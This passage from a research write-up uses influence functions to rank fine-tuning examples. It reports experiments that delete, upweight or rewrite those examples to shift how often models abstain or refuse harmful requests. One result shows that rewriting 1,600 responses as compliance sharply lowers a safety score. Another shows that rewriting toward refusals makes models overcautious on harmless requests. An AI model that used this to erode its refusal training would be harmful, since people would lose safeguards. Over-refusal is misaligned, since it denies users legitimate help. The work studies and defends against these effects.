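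The experiment used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It used the top 1,600 examples from each ranking, which should make abstention more likely, and the bottom 1,600, which should make it less likely. It tested three changes to these examples: deleting them, doubling their weight in training, and rewriting their responses. All runs for a model used the same starting parameters and data order.

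Deleting the top-ranked examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects. Sometimes the change went in the wrong direction, and using more examples or a larger weight did not make the results more consistent. Rewriting the examples had much stronger effects. The researchers kept each prompt and replaced its response with one of 80 general statements saying that the model cannot answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

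| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

All three kinds of rewriting add 1,600 abstentions to the data, so the number of abstentions cannot explain the differences. A new response had more effect at the prompts selected by the ranking than at random prompts. Rankings by several other methods, including plain gradient products and TRAK, gave weaker or less lasting results on OLMo2-1B.

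The rewritten data made the models somewhat too cautious. For OLMo2-7B with the bottom-ranked examples rewritten, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%, though overall accuracy at deciding when to answer stayed at 70%. Tests of the smallest model's general knowledge and reasoning showed no loss beyond what random rewriting caused.

The influence function helps to explain the difference between deletion and rewriting. Write I(z) for the score of an example with its original response, and I(z′) for the score of the same prompt with the new response. For small changes to a dataset of n examples, the target quantity changes by roughly

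**−I(z)/n after deletion, and [I(z′) − I(z)]/n after rewriting.**

Rewriting a training example, like swapping preference labels, adds a new influence as well as removing the old one. In the invented example about the summariser, the corrupted summary raised the log odds of "China" against "England" by 0.40, so deleting it lowers the odds from 2 to 1.34. If the corrected summary would lower the log odds by 0.40, replacing the corrupted summary with it lowers the odds from 2 to 0.90, making England, the correct country, more probable than China.

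One of the bottom-ranked examples contains a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know". The original response compares them confidently, while the rewritten one states that the model cannot say. Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores using the new responses and the same model. The bottom-ranked examples, which had counted against abstention, now counted strongly in favour of it.

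The formula also shows that the original score is an imperfect guide to rewriting, because the score contains only I(z). Rewriting an example that already has a good response gains little. For instance, Luo and colleagues picked the prompts that the model's activations marked most clearly as unanswerable and rewrote the responses as abstentions. This achieved little, presumably because many of the responses were already abstentions.

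### Rewriting for safety

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table gives one of their safety scores, which is higher when the model is better at resisting disguised harmful requests. The model trained on the original data scored 0.792.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
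| Double weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten as agreement to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples gave the same score as deleting the bottom-ranked ones, although the first should have made the model less safe and the second should have made it safer. Rewriting the responses as refusals did work, and worked better on ranked examples than on random ones. In the last row, however, the top-ranked examples did only slightly more damage than random ones.

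Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals made the model safer but lowered its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. The researchers attribute the drop to the breadth of the target, which combined many kinds of harmful request.

### What the reference tells an editor

A production-only score for an undesired output identifies examples that made it more likely, but not what the model should have learned from them. A contrastive measure requires a reference output from the start, and someone rewriting a response can find the correction by comparing the undesired output with the reference. For the false summary, the correction is to name the country given in the article.

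The editor still has to apply this to each example separately, because some high-scoring summaries will be accurate reports about China, and replacing the name in those would introduce a new error. With the corrupted summaries, the editor can tell whether the name is wrong by comparing each summary with its article.

Abstention is easier because one general reply fits almost any unanswerable question, so Luo and colleagues did not need a separate correction for each response. They note that their approach suits behaviours with a clear alternative like this. Preference data already contains the alternative, so Goodfire could swap the labels.

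References made up of many unrelated texts give much less guidance. The average of thousands of harmless passages may help locate toxic documents, but an editor could not use it to repair any one of them.

Replacing training documents may not remove a behaviour, even when the new documents differ from the old ones only in that behaviour. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks from their training data, but the model continued to use bold type, probably because it had learned to do so earlier.

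### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares retraining on data filtered by a contrastive score with retraining on data filtered by a production-only version of the same score. Paulo and colleagues used a contrastive target and Luo and colleagues used a production-only one, but neither study used both. The probe and EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's study differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the contrast. We therefore can't attribute the success of the bad-advice study to the contrast, or the weak effects of deletion in the abstention study to its absence.

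The bad-advice experiment could provide the missing test with few changes. A production-only version would use only the misaligned answers, without subtracting the aligned ones, and keep the same model, training examples and approximation to the Hessian. The comparison would take 36 training runs, with 12 for each version and 12 for random removal. It might well need more, because the existing ranking changed the misalignment rate by only five percentage points, and the difference between the two rankings could easily be smaller.
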